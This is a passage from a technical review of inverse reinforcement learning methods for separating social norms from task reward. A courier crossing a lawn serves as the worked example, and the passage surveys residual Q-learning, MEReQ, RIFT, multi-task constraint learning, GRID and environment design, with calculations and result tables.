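The formula also assumes that the courier controls what happens. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* describes it as a simplified form, for deterministic environments, of a more general method called *maximum causal entropy* IRL. The assumption matters for norms against harm. The courier with the wide parcel, who steps in the flower bed one time in ten at a penalty of 3, loses 0.3 on average by taking the narrow path. She should therefore choose it e^−0.3 = 0.74 times as often as an equally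 fast path with no flowers. The simple formula instead adds up the outcomes, which gives 0.9 + 0.1 × e^−3 = 0.905, as if she could choose whether to step in the flowers. Even an infinite penalty lowers this figure only to 0.9, so no penalty on trampled flowers would let an observer using the simple formula reproduce her behaviour.

In a long task, the observer also has to recompute the softmax policy each time the weights change, either by calculation or by running the policy in a simulator. This step takes most of the computing time.

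### Counting the task twice

Ordinary IRL software can't take R as an input, so it learns the whole reward. For the courier it finds totals of −5.10 for the lawn, −3.31 for the left path and −4 for the right, or the same numbers plus a constant. If an engineer mistakes this for the reward for good manners and adds the task reward to make the robot quick as well, the totals become −7.10, −7.31 and −8. The model then crosses the lawn on 45% of deliveries instead of 10%, and a robot that always takes the route with the highest total crosses it every time.

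The courier was hurrying when she gave the demonstrations, so the learned reward already penalised time. Adding R, which is −1 per minute, raises the penalty to 2 units per minute, so the lawn penalty of 3.10 equals only 1.55 minutes of walking. An engineer who subtracted 1 from every minute's residual got the same 45%, because this is the same change as adding R.

The mistake is harder to notice when the learned reward is a neural network, because nobody can read from it how much each feature is rewarded or penalised. A comparison with the record would still reveal the mistake. Building R into the learner also guards against it. In adversarial IRL, the engineer can put R into the classifier's score and let training adjust only the rest, as Glazer and colleagues do across several tasks at once.

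### Demonstrations without the goal

Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoided double counting by changing the demonstrations. His robot moves around a burning warehouse, simulated as a grid. It earns task reward for time spent on one tile, G, which could stand for calling the fire brigade or fighting the fire. Lost workers wander about, and the robot can rescue them by moving onto their tiles within the 100 steps of an episode. Rescues earn no task reward. Peschl supplied ten human demonstrations that mostly head for the workers and neglect G. A reward learned from these demonstrations does not include the goal, so adding the task reward counts the goal only once.

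Adversarial IRL learns the norm reward from these demonstrations while the policy trains on

λ × (learned reward − log policy) + (1 − λ) × R

summed over the episode. The "− log policy" term rewards unpredictability and produces softmax behaviour. Dividing by λ shows what λ does: the robot acts like a softmax chooser whose total reward is the learned reward plus (1 − λ)/λ times R. At λ = 0.5 the two count equally, and at λ = 0.1 the task reward counts nine times as much as the learned one.

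Peschl reports that at λ = 0.1 the robot did well on the goal while saving people as the demonstrators had. The results, which he calls preliminary, are a single graph of people saved and time on G for different values of λ, averaged over 100 episodes. He doesn't compare the method with any other. He acknowledges that an engineer could have written the rescue reward by hand, and that the method assumes the demonstrated norms don't conflict.

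With ordinary demonstrations, the courier's learned reward would already contain R, and by the same formula her model would cross the lawn on 45% of deliveries at λ = 0.5. The method therefore depends on how well the instruction gets demonstrators to ignore the goal. The opposite mismatch is as bad. An observer who fitted Peschl's demonstrations with R held fixed would find that the demonstrators gave up a lot of reward by staying away from G, and would infer a norm against going there. Peschl's own classifier may have learned some of this aversion, because time on G reliably distinguishes the robot from a person. That might be one reason why R needed so much weight.

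Leaving out the goal has two drawbacks. First, the demonstrators never weigh the norm against the task, so their behaviour doesn't show how to trade one off against the other, and the engineer has to choose the trade-off through λ. The courier's 10% crossing rate, by contrast, implies a penalty for crossing the grass equivalent to 3.10 minutes. Second, the design suits duties to act better than prohibitions. A person with no parcel to deliver has no reason to cross the lawn, so staying off it is not evidence that they are following a norm.

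Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, find the exchange rate between the norm and task rewards by asking an expert. They first learn the norm reward separately and divide it by the total that an imitating policy earns, because its scale is otherwise arbitrary. Then, while the robot trains, they show the expert pairs of its trajectories and ask which is better. The algorithm uses a two-option softmax rule to update its estimate of the weights on the two rewards after each answer, and picks the pair whose answer should narrow them down most. In one test, six lost people stand on a 6-by-6 grid and the robot earns 0.1 for each step at a fire extinguisher. The demonstrations were 50 runs by a program that maximised the number of people saved. After 25 questions, the robot saved everyone and spent the remaining time at the extinguisher. After ten, it also saved everyone but spent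 less time there. A program gave the answers, always preferring the run with more people saved, so these figures do not show how many questions a hesitant person would need to answer.

### When the goal exists only as a policy

A firm may have a robot that delivers parcels well but no record of the reward that trained it. It can still add a norm. *Residual Q-learning*, from Li, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Q-Learning*, a different group from the one behind *NormGym*, finds the softmax policy for R plus a residual r without knowing R. It requires the existing policy π to be a softmax policy for R. With both temperatures at 1, the method starts from a guess at Q_r, the extra value that the residual gives each action, and repeats the update

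Q_r(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ × expected log [ sum over next actions a′ of π(a′ | s′) × exp(Q_r(s′, a′)) ]

The new policy is then proportional to π(a | s) × exp(Q_r(s, a)).

R drops out in two stages. Write Q and v for the values of actions and states under R alone, and Q̂ and v̂ for their values under R + r:

Q̂ = R + r + γ × expected v̂(s′)
Q = R + γ × expected v(s′)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes R and leaves Q_r = r + γ × expected (v̂ − v). The values v̂ and v are still unknown, but the softmax rule gives Q = log π + v, so Q̂ = Q_r + log π + v. Since v is the same for every action in a state, it can be taken out of the softmax sum, and v̂ − v becomes the logarithm in the update. That logarithm depends only on Q_r and π, so the calculation needs no information about R beyond the policy's probabilities.

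For the courier's single choice at the gate, the method multiplies each route's share by one factor. A robot trained only for speed takes the three routes 79%, 11% and 11% of the time. Multiplying these shares by e^−3.10, e^0.69 and 1, then rescaling them to sum to 100%, gives 10%, 60% and 30%. This calculation doesn't use the travel times in minutes.

Li, Tang and colleagues tested versions of the method in simulation on balancing a pole, driving a car up a hill, motorway driving and parking, and report that the new policies met the added objective while maintaining performance on the original task. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the update is equivalent to ordinary softmax reinforcement learning with the reward r + log π. Log π differs from R only by shaping, so, like shaping, the method is exact where π was trained but may go wrong if the dynamics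 change.

The existing policy must reflect only the task. Li, Tang and colleagues had policies copied from people in mind, but a policy copied from the courier already avoids the grass. Adding her residual to that 10/60/30 policy gives 0.3/80/20, which counts the norm twice. Wang and colleagues also point out that real policies need not be optimal or follow the softmax rule, and if they don't, their errors appear in log π as preferences.

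An engineer who does not know the policy's temperature has to guess a multiplier for log π, which Li, Tang and colleagues treat as a setting to tune. If the right value for the courier is 1 and the engineer chooses 2, the task counts twice and the lawn's share is again 45%. The method also needs a lot of training. According to *Residual-MPPI* (2024), the method's version for continuous movements was trained for 4 million steps on simulated robots and did much worse with 2,000. *Residual-MPPI* instead plans ahead with the old policy, and with those 2,000 steps it matched the fully trained version's total reward on three of the robots.

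### Learning the residual from takeovers

Residual Q-learning requires the engineer to supply the residual. Chen and colleagues designed MEReQ to infer it from a supervisor's takeovers. The gradient is the one from maximum-entropy IRL, and it turns out that the learner can compute it without R. The observed feature counts come from the supervisor's steps, and the predicted counts come from running the current policy in a simulator. A speed-trained robot at the courier's gate crosses the lawn on 79 runs in 100, and she crosses on 10, which gives the same gradient of −0.69. Each round of MEReQ has two parts:

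1. The robot works under supervision, and the supervisor takes over and hands back control at will.
2. In the simulator, the learner alternates between a gradient step on the residual's weights and residual Q-learning with the new weights.

The rounds stop when the supervisor is in control for less than a chosen share of the time.

In a simulated motorway task, the original policy earned reward for speed and lost it for collisions, and the supervisor also wanted the car to stay in the right-hand lane. In the other task, a robot arm pushed a wine bottle to a goal, and the supervisor wanted it to push near the bottom. Chen and colleagues ran each task first with a program that took over under fixed rules, and again with a person as supervisor. The person used a keyboard for the car and a joystick-like controller for a real arm. For each method, they counted the steps of supervisor control needed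 before the supervisor was in control less than 5% of the time. The figures are means with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task and supervisor | MEReQ | Max-ent IRL, starting from the old policy | Max-ent IRL, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, program | 2,252 ± 408 | 4,330 ± 1,255 | 4,363 ± 1,266 |
| Bottle, program | 2,342 ± 424 | 2,976 ± 933 | 5,298 ± 2,000 |
| Motorway, person | 654 ± 174 | 1,270 ± 440 | 2,482 ± 390 |
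| Bottle, person | 423 ± 107 | 564 ± 35 | 879 ± 56 |

Learning only the residual reward clearly beat learning the whole reward from scratch. Its advantage over starting from the old policy is less certain, because the intervals for the bottle task overlap and the human results come from three runs per method. In the simulated bottle task, the MEReQ policy earned −140.5 on average, compared with −115.9 for the supervisor's policy and −157.5 for the best competing method.

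The experiments gave the learner the right features, including distance from the right-hand lane and height above the table, so they test how fast it learns a weight, not whether it finds the norm. The bottle preference is also instrumental caution that the original reward left out, rather than a norm, because the supervisor pushes low to keep the bottle from tipping over. MEReQ treats it the same way as lane-keeping because both are differences between a person and a policy.

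Takeovers are also a biased sample. They begin where the robot has gone wrong, but MEReQ takes its predicted counts from whole runs. Suppose the lane feature is 1 in the right-hand lane, 0.5 in the middle and 0 on the left. A supervisor who takes over on the left and steers across for four steps might score 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, an average of 0.63. If the robot already averages 0.9, the gradient is negative, and the learner lowers the reward for the right-hand lane just after the supervisor has shown a preference for it. Chen and colleagues also count most of the robot's unsupervised steps before each takeover as good behaviour. They say this reduces variance, and it should also reduce the bias. Leaving these steps out raised the number of steps required from 2,342 to 3,338 on the bottle task, but made little difference on the motorway.

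### Learning from a stop button

A supervisor may be able to stop the robot but not steer it. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, assign a reward of −1 to the step on which a stop happens and 0 to all other steps. Their method, RIFT, adds this reward to the existing policy by residual Q-learning.

A stop rules out a behaviour but does not show what should replace it. In a simulated landing, Pronovost and colleagues had a supervisor stop any spacecraft that came down too fast near the ground. RLIF, an earlier method that learns only to avoid stops, learned to stay away from the ground. RIFT learned to land, because the old policy had been heading for the landing pad. As the weight on the old policy π shrinks towards zero, RIFT solves a softmax problem in which log π is the reward and only behaviour that never triggers a stop is allowed.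 Anything about the task that the stops don't determine therefore comes from the old policy. Pronovost and colleagues checked this by giving RIFT an old policy that had learned only from stops. That policy landed almost half the time, and RIFT did not improve it. They also prove that if more than one behaviour avoids stops, no rule for choosing among them is best for every task.

All the supervisors were programs. When the supervisor stopped the spacecraft whenever an action was much worse than the best one, RIFT landed on 99% of flights and RLIF on 62%. When the stops came 32 steps late, RIFT still landed on 99% and RLIF on 1%. When the supervisor missed 99% of the stops it should have made, RIFT landed on 95% and RLIF on 20%. Mistaken stops hurt RIFT more, because they cut flights short and the learner never saw the rest. When about 99% of otherwise sound flights ended in a mistaken stop,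 RIFT fell to 61%, no better than RLIF.

Pronovost and colleagues found that if stopping a flight counted as the end of the task, the policy learned to avoid stops even when they carried no penalty, and its success rate collapsed. Ending early meant losing all the later reward, which is another case of reward depending on how long a task lasts. They now record that the flight was cut off but still credit the learner with the value of the state it had reached.

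Nothing fixes the scale of the −1 penalty relative to the task reward. If π is the old policy and ω is the weight on it, a robot that a resident stops on every crossing will cross the lawn with probability proportional to π × exp(−1/ω). At ω = 1, the courier's speed-trained robot still crosses 58% of the time. At ω = 0.01, the larger of the two usual values (the other is 0.001), it never crosses and splits its deliveries evenly between the other two paths. Only ω = 0.32 gives the courier's penalty of 3.10, and the stops can't be used to identify that value, because a resident who presses the button every time might be mildly irritated or furious.

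A demonstration shows what a person does, including their habits, but a stop shows what they object to in the robot's behaviour. If the residents let the robot use the right path but stop it on the grass, keeping left is probably the courier's own habit, and disapproval, which is part of the definition of a norm, applies only to walking on the lawn. Stops also cover behaviour that demonstrators never show, such as loitering among the flowers. If the residents react quickly, the timing of their stops can even separate the two norms that deliveries can't. A resident who minds trampled grass should stop the robot when it steps onto the lawn, and one who minds mud on the path should stop it when it steps off. The meaning of a stop also depends on who holds the button, since a supervisor from the firm may stop the robot on the right path because couriers have always gone left. Anyone would stop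 it from tipping over a bottle, so that stop is little evidence of the residents' norms.

| Method | What the observer must have | What it returns | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL with R fixed | R, the features, the dynamics and ordinary demonstrations | Residual weights in the units of R | A missing feature or an error in R distorts the weights |
| Ordinary IRL, adding R afterwards | R and ordinary demonstrations | A reward that contains R twice | Makes norms look cheap compared with the task |
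| Adversarial IRL on demonstrations without the goal | R, a simulator and people who can show the norm alone | A norm reward and a policy | The engineer has to choose the exchange rate, and prohibitions hardly show |
| The same, with questions about pairs of runs | Also an expert who compares runs | Weights for the task and the norms | The answers may not fit any fixed weights |
| Residual Q-learning | A policy for the task alone, and the residual | A new policy, but no estimate of R | Copies norms or mistakes already in the old policy |
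| MEReQ | A policy for the task alone, the features, a simulator and a supervisor who takes over | Residual weights and a new policy | Takeovers start from unusual states, and cover caution as well as norms |
| RIFT | A policy for the task and a stop button | A new policy that avoids stops | The size of the penalty is arbitrary, and the old policy decides whatever stops leave open |

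## Choosing demonstrations across tasks and people

The observer can start to break up the courier's residual by planning which demonstrations to collect, and the most useful thing to change is the goal. The firm can send her through the same garden with a parcel, a breakfast tray or a sack of compost. For each job i,

total rewardᵢ = Rᵢ + N

The observer knows every Rᵢ, and N is whatever she brings to all the jobs, including any norm about the grass.

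Suppose the lawn's residual is −3.1 with parcels, −2.9 with trays and −3.2 with compost, while her preference for the left path is +0.69 with parcels and about 0 with the other loads. The lawn penalty is similar in every job, but she favours the left path only when delivering parcels, so the observer should look for something missing from that task's reward, such as a parcel shelf on the left side of the porch. If the observer had seen only parcel deliveries, both numbers would have looked equally like norms.

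N is free of the mistakes in R that affect a single job, but it is not yet the norm reward, because she also brings her tastes, her caution and many of her habits to every job.

### Letting the observer choose the tasks

Amin and colleagues study repeated IRL, where N is the person's θ*, and ask how many tasks an observer has to see before knowing it. θ* gives every state a number between −1 and 1, with one reference state fixed at 0 to settle the added constant. The person acts optimally for θ* + R. A demonstration reveals how much time she spends in each state, with later time discounted.

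If the observer can design the tasks, a binary search is enough. Suppose there are three places, the lawn, the vegetable patch and the terrace, with the pavement as the reference. The person starts in one of the three at random and can either stay there permanently or step onto the pavement, where she remains and earns 0. If she leaves the lawn, θ* + R must be at most 0 there, and if she stays, it must be at least 0. The observer sets R so that her choice halves the remaining range for θ*. If the true value for the lawn is −0.6, the search goes as follows.

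| Task | R on the lawn | What she does | θ* for the lawn lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Leaves | −1 and 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Leaves | −1 and −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Stays | −0.75 and −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.625 | Stays | −0.625 and −0.5 |

The midpoint of the last range is at most 0.0625 from the truth, so four demonstrations reach an accuracy of 0.1. The same four reach that accuracy for the vegetable patch and the terrace, because the observer sets a separate R for each place and learns what the person does in all three. The number of demonstrations therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/accuracy, not with the number of states. Amin and colleagues add that a slightly longer proof works even if R is always zero and the observer can change only the environment.

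A real courier's penalty for crossing the lawn is harder to find, because she doesn't always take the better option. The firm could vary how many minutes the shortcut saves and look for the point where she switches. Suppose it saves 4 minutes and her penalty is 3.10. At temperature 1, choosing between the lawn and the right path, she still takes the path 29% of the time. When she does, a search that relied on a single delivery would permanently discard the half of the range that contains the answer. Each step therefore needs several deliveries, and more as the search nears the point where she is equally likely to take either route.

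### When tasks arrive in any order

Usually the firm's customers decide what the next job is. Amin and colleagues therefore study a robot that proposes a policy for each task as it comes, and they count how often a person objects. The person objects only if the policy is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε, and then demonstrates what she would have done.

Their algorithm keeps a region of candidate values for θ*, in the shape of an ellipsoid (a stretched ball), and acts as if the centre were the truth. After an objection, it removes every candidate that rates the robot's behaviour above the person's, which cuts the region through its centre. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and continues. With d unknown numbers, each cut multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). Candidates very close to θ* always survive, so the region can't shrink for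 ever, and the number of objections is at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

For the three places and a tolerance of 0.1, this is 24 × 4.24, or about 102 objections, compared with four demonstrations when the observer chooses the tasks.

Part of that gap is unavoidable. Amin and colleagues construct an adversary that tests one place at a time and sets R so that staying and leaving look equally good to the robot. Any robot is then wrong about half the time. A pass through all d places causes d/2 mistakes on average and halves each range, so the total grows as d × log(1/ε). With three places and a tolerance of 0.1, this argument gives roughly five mistakes. A better algorithm might make far fewer than 102 mistakes, but none can match the binary search on every sequence of tasks.

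The bound also doesn't guarantee that the robot ever learns θ*. If the firm sends it on the same delivery every day, it learns nothing more after the first objection, though it also makes no further mistakes. Learning from objections is fine for small courtesies but works poorly for serious norms, because the robot learns not to enter the resident's bedroom only after it has done so.

Amin and colleagues also cover the case where each demonstration is a single trip. The person then starts from the state where the robot went wrong, because she might never reach it from a fresh start. One trip is a noisy sample of her behaviour, so the algorithm collects a batch of mistakes before each cut. With four states, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives batches of 28 mistakes.

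### One garden, many goals

Between these two cases is a firm that can change the job but not the garden. Whether it can learn θ* then depends on how much the available behaviours differ. Amin and colleagues write each behaviour as a column of numbers that records how much of each feature it involves, subtract the average column from all of them, and take the d-th largest *singular value* of the result. This score, the *spread*, measures how far the behaviours differ in the direction in which they differ least. If it is above zero, the observer can choose a sequence of task rewards that brings the error in each number down to

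ε × √((K − 1)/2) ÷ spread

where K is the number of behaviours.

The courier has three routes, described by two features, crossing the lawn and taking the left path. The columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the spread is 0.58, and the error is at most 1.7ε. Suppose the features are instead "on grass" and "on slippery ground", and the lawn is the only place with either. Every route then has both features or neither, so the spread is 0, and changing the load or the deadline can't help distinguish respect for the grass from fear of falling. If the firm opens a path over slippery tiles, the spread rises to 0.29 (with the columns scaled to add up to at most 1), and the two motives can be told apart.

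This calculation needs only a list of routes and features, so the firm can do it before anyone carries a parcel. But it applies only to rewards on states. For a penalty on stepping onto or off the lawn, the right check is the rank condition for different dynamics.

### Jobs that tempt the demonstrator

Demonstrations reveal a norm only when following it means giving up some task reward. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise for hard constraints. In its example, a kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The learner knows each task's reward and looks for a constraint that forbids what an expert could have done to get more reward but didn't. The algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the reward under the current constraint and picking the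 constraint that best separates this policy from the expert's behaviour.

With a single task, the learner tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. A courier who delivers to only one house never enters the neighbour's drive, because she has no reason to. A robot learning from her may conclude that the drive is out of bounds and refuse to deliver the neighbour's parcel. A second job that takes her up the drive corrects this. Kim and colleagues therefore train one policy for each task and a single constraint that all the policies must satisfy. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already posed the problem of a constraint shared across tasks, with the example of a car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going.

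Kim and colleagues also work out when demonstrations would determine a constraint exactly, up to its scale. The observer needs as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, no policy may be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must restrict every one of them. A garden with two states and two actions needs four such policies, and one with 100 squares and five moves needs 500. They conclude that exact recovery is a misleading goal in realistic problems. For a single task, they prove a weaker result: given enough rounds, the learned policy earns at least as much task reward as the expert and is almost as safe.

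An expert whose behaviour the constraint does not change adds nothing to this count. Similarly, under a soft penalty, some experts' choices are less informative than others. If the observer knows that the courier's temperature is 1 and watches 100 choices between the lawn and the right path, the standard error of the estimated penalty depends on how many minutes the shortcut saves.

| Minutes saved | Share of trips across the lawn | Standard error of the penalty |
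|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 48% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 95% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 3.15 |

The most informative jobs are those in which the task and the norm influence the courier's choice about equally. A firm that records only its most urgent deliveries will find that couriers cross lawns but will learn almost nothing about how much they dislike it. The observer can't know in advance how large a saving makes a courier willing to cross, so the first deliveries should cover a wide range of savings from crossing, and later ones should concentrate on the range where the courier sometimes crosses and sometimes doesn't.

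### A shared reward for a robot arm

Glazer and colleagues tested whether varying the task helps when neural networks do the learning. They used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pushing a button. Each task has a known reward, and they added a hidden "common-sense" reward that was the same across tasks. In one experiment the hidden reward was for moving the arm at a speed of 0.8, and in the other it was for actions of size 3. The experts were agents trained on the sum of the two rewards.

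The learner is a form of adversarial IRL. For task t, its classifier gives each step the probability

exp(f + Rₜ) ÷ (exp(f + Rₜ) + πₜ)

of coming from the expert. Here πₜ is the probability that the learner's own policy for that task takes the action. Each task has its own policy and its own known Rₜ, but all the classifiers share one network f, so f can only capture what the tasks have in common. At the start f is random and disturbs the training, so Glazer and colleagues scale it by how much task reward the policy is already earning.

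They then judged f by training a new agent from scratch on the task reward plus f. When f was learned from a single task, the agent that had trained alongside it behaved like the expert, but the new agent did not, even on the same task. The correlation between f and the true hidden reward was 0.18. A classifier that trains alongside a policy only has to be accurate on the steps that policy currently takes, and a new agent starts out taking different steps.

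Next they learned f from five versions of one task that differed only in the target, such as where the drawer was. New agents reached 82% to 93% of the speed required by the hidden standard on new targets, but only 20% to 50% on other tasks. An agent trained without f reached about 40% in the later experiment, so f seems to have carried over almost nothing to other tasks because the demonstrations varied only in their target.

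With six different tasks and five targets in each, f transferred to a task it had never seen.

| Agent on the unseen task | Speed (0.8 required) | Success | Action size (3 required) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, trained on the true hidden reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Trained on task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Trained on task reward and f | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
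| Multi-task IRL that learns each whole reward | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

The correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size. The method in the last row had expert demonstrations from the test task but was not given R, and it did worse than an agent that ignored the demonstrations.

This is good evidence that a varied set of tasks and a known R help, but weak evidence about norms. People don't disapprove of a robot arm for moving at 0.3 instead of 0.8, and the experts pursued exactly the kind of sum that the method assumes. The two hidden rewards also reward the same behaviour in every state of every task. A norm such as "Don't put a wet cup on a book" applies only where there are a cup and a book, so the tasks would have to include some books for the method to learn it.

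Many other methods pool tasks for a different purpose. *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) trains an agent on several goals so that it can recognise a new one from fewer than 100 trajectories. Tran and colleagues build each task's reward from a small set of shared functions. Such methods share reward components between tasks, but they don't isolate a component that stays the same in all of them.

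### What different people have in common

A private taste survives any number of changes in the job, because the person brings it along. The remedy is to change the person. Chang, Kyi and colleagues (2026), in *Do as the Romans Do*, propose a method called GRID for a population of agents with different goals. It splits each agent's reward into a general part, which is the same for everyone, and a specific part, which also depends on a short list of numbers that stands for the agent. Neural networks represent both parts, and training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

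- The reconstruction loss is the squared gap between the sum of the two parts and the agent's actual reward.
- The emphasis loss is −exp(general) ÷ (exp(general) + exp(specific)), which is lowest when the general part supplies most of the reward.
- The embedding loss is the error of another network that tries to recover the agent's list of numbers from a state, an action and the reward. It keeps the specific part informative about who is acting.

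Without the emphasis loss, the specific part can explain everything. Chang and colleagues showed this on three made-up rewards, cos x + x, cos x and cos x − x, whose common part is cos x. With the loss, GRID recovered the cosine, up to a constant. When they removed the loss and made the specific network as large as the general one, the general reward became zero everywhere. When they restored the loss but kept the large network, part of the cosine ended up in the specific rewards. The split therefore depends on the engineer's decision to make the general part explain as much as possible, which resembles the assumption by Chen, Paleja and colleagues that personal styles should be small.

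The main test used a simulated four-lane motorway. All three demonstrators earned reward for speed and lost it for collisions, and each preferred a different lane. Chang and colleagues trained an agent on the general reward alone and compared it with two methods that pool the demonstrations. They scored all three methods on the true shared reward, across 50 runs each.

| Method | Shared reward | Steps survived | Evenness across lanes (maximum 2.0) |
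|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 34.7 | 37.9 | 1.98 |
| Behavioural cloning | 29.8 | 31.7 | 1.93 |
| Adversarial IRL | 28.8 | 30.4 | 1.89 |

The demonstrators survived 33.0 steps on average. The pooled methods tended towards one of the middle lanes, as if they had averaged the three preferences. Chang and colleagues then trained each agent to prefer the fourth lane, which no demonstrator had favoured. The GRID agent spent 35% of the maximum time there, compared with 27% for behavioural cloning and 19% for adversarial IRL.

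The comparison favours GRID, because GRID learns from a record of each demonstrator's reward while the other two see only behaviour. Anyone who has those rewards on a common scale has already solved most of the problem. In the cosine example, simply averaging the three functions gives exactly cos x. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that if the rewards come from IRL, the split can only be as good as the IRL. An observer of couriers also faces the risk that IRL gives one courier a penalty for stepping onto the lawn and her colleague an equivalent penalty for stepping off it. GRID would then find a personal difference between them, even though they behave identically in the record.

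For anyone looking for norms, the larger difficulty with GRID, as with the method of Chen, Paleja and colleagues, is that demonstrators share much more than norms. Chang and colleagues begin with pedestrians who all obey a crossing signal, which is a norm, and people who all walk round a slippery patch of floor, which is ordinary caution. The general reward includes both, as well as skill. On the motorway, it consists of going fast without crashing, which any competent driver would want even with no other people around. This helps to train a capable agent, which is GRID's purpose, but an observer who wants the norm still has to subtract R, and what remains includes any habit that everyone has.

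The demonstrators also need to vary. If every courier on the estate trained under the same supervisor, who always kept left, their habit of keeping left will look like a general norm. Averaging over more of that supervisor's trainees won't remove the bias.

### Changing the company

Some of what looks like norm-following is concern for a particular person. Villin and Dimitrakakis study this by changing who works together. In Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent i in a group of n has the reward

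own reward rᵢ + λᵢ × average of the other members' own rewards

The altruism level λ is 0 for someone who ignores the others, 1 for someone who values their welfare as much as her own, and negative for someone who likes to see them do badly.

Suppose Ann spends half a minute holding a gate for her colleague Bea, who is carrying a crate and saves 2 minutes. If Ann's λ is 0.5, holding the gate is worth −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = +0.5 to her. But it is also worth +0.5 if she doesn't care about Bea and gets 1 unit of pleasure from holding gates. An observer can't separate these two explanations by watching Ann and Bea for longer. Watching Ann with Carl would help, because his hands are free and he saves only 0.4 minutes. Holding the gate for him is worth −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3 to Ann if she is altruistic, but still +0.5 if she enjoys holding gates.

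Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that this works in general for softmax-like agents. If the observer sees each agent in two groups, and the groups behave differently enough to satisfy a rank condition like the one for different dynamics, the data determine every λ exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant. Only one additional person is needed to form three groups in which everyone appears at least twice. For example, a pair of couriers needs one more colleague and three pairings.

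In tests on simulated agents playing randomly generated three-player games, the paper's best method had an altruism error of 0.024 with four different groups and 0.352 with one, where random guessing scores 1. The total number of demonstrations was the same in both cases. Another of its methods gained much less from the extra groups, with an error of 0.040 with four and 0.059 with one. In a four-player test with six agents, more groups also meant fewer demonstrations of each, so beyond some point adding another group gave no net gain in information.

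In the second test, three chefs with slightly hostile attitudes worked in pairs in a small kitchen. The learner watched all three pairings, then had to produce an artificial partner with any chosen λ, including values far more generous than any it had seen. Its partners affected the remaining chef almost exactly as partners built from the true rewards would have. An earlier method, which had watched only one pair, misjudged what the chef wanted, so raising its partners' intended altruism did not help the chef and sometimes made the chef do worse.

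The model assumes that people know each other's preferences and are equally kind to everyone. The second assumption is doubtful, since real colleagues hold gates more readily for friends. The altruism level is also not a norm reward. If couriers expect each other to hold the gate for whoever comes next, Ann will do it for Bea and Carl alike, and the model will include it in her own reward, along with the things she enjoys. Changing who is present rules out concern for particular people as an explanation, but not courtesy to everyone.

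### Planning the set

Each change helps distinguish only some explanations, and people's time is limited, so an observer can choose what to record next based on what is still uncertain. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a maze with three goal squares. A person who always starts in the same maze always walks to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out about the other two. Moving some walls leads the person to the other goals. They note that such changes are often easy to make, since moving an object or adding an obstacle already creates a new environment.

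Their rule for choosing the next environment uses *Bayesian regret*. For each available environment, the learner finds the policy that does best on average over the rewards it still considers possible, and calculates how far this policy is expected to fall short of the best one for the true reward. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where the shortfall is largest.

For example, suppose the observer thinks the two lawn penalties of 3, A for stepping on and B for stepping off, are equally likely.

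| Setting | Best the robot can do without knowing | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delivery to the door | Right path, which is best under both | 0 |
| Trip from a shed on the lawn to the door, one route only | No choice | 0 |
| Table on the lawn, 1.5 minutes from the gate | Use the table | 0.25 |
| Table on the lawn, 2.5 minutes from the gate | Table and door are equally good | 0.75 |

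The trip from the shed scores 0, even though its reward differs under A and B, because the robot has nothing to decide there. The further table is the most informative setting. A courier at temperature 1, choosing between that table and the right path to the door, would use the table 18% of the time under A and 82% under B, so the majority choice over five deliveries identifies the correct penalty about 95% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that if the regret is zero in every environment the robot might meet, acting on the average of the remaining rewards is optimal in all of them, so the observer can stop.

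The rule can choose only between explanations that somebody has listed. If "the grass is slippery" isn't among the candidate rewards, no regret calculation will ask for a dry lawn. A sensible order of work is therefore:

1. List the explanations for the residual that are still possible, including dull ones such as a missing risk or a shelf on the left, with a plausible range for the size of each.
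2. Choose jobs with really different goals, in which the quickest behaviour would break the suspected norm.
3. Calculate the spread, or the rank where the dynamics change, for the planned set. If two explanations predict the same behaviour in every planned job, add a job that splits them.
4. Record a first batch with a wide range of stakes, then concentrate on the stakes at which the person wavers.
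5. Repeat the core jobs with other people, from different employers or estates if possible, and note who did what and who was with them.
6. Spend what is left of the budget where the expected shortfall is largest, but keep one job and one person out of the estimation so that there is something to check the result against.

With 300 deliveries to spend on the courier's estate, the plan might look like this.

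| What changes | Deliveries | What it separates | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved by the shortcut | 100 | The size of the penalty from the courier's temperature | Everything that keeps her off the grass |
| Dry lawn, wet lawn and slippery tiles | 50 | Fear of falling from respect for the grass | Respect for the grass from a dislike of grass |
| Table on the lawn | 20 | Stepping on from stepping off | The reason for either |
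| Trays and compost instead of parcels | 50 | What she brings to every job from errors in one task reward | Norms with tastes and general habits |
| Three other couriers | 60 | Private tastes from what couriers share | Norms with shared skill, caution and habits |
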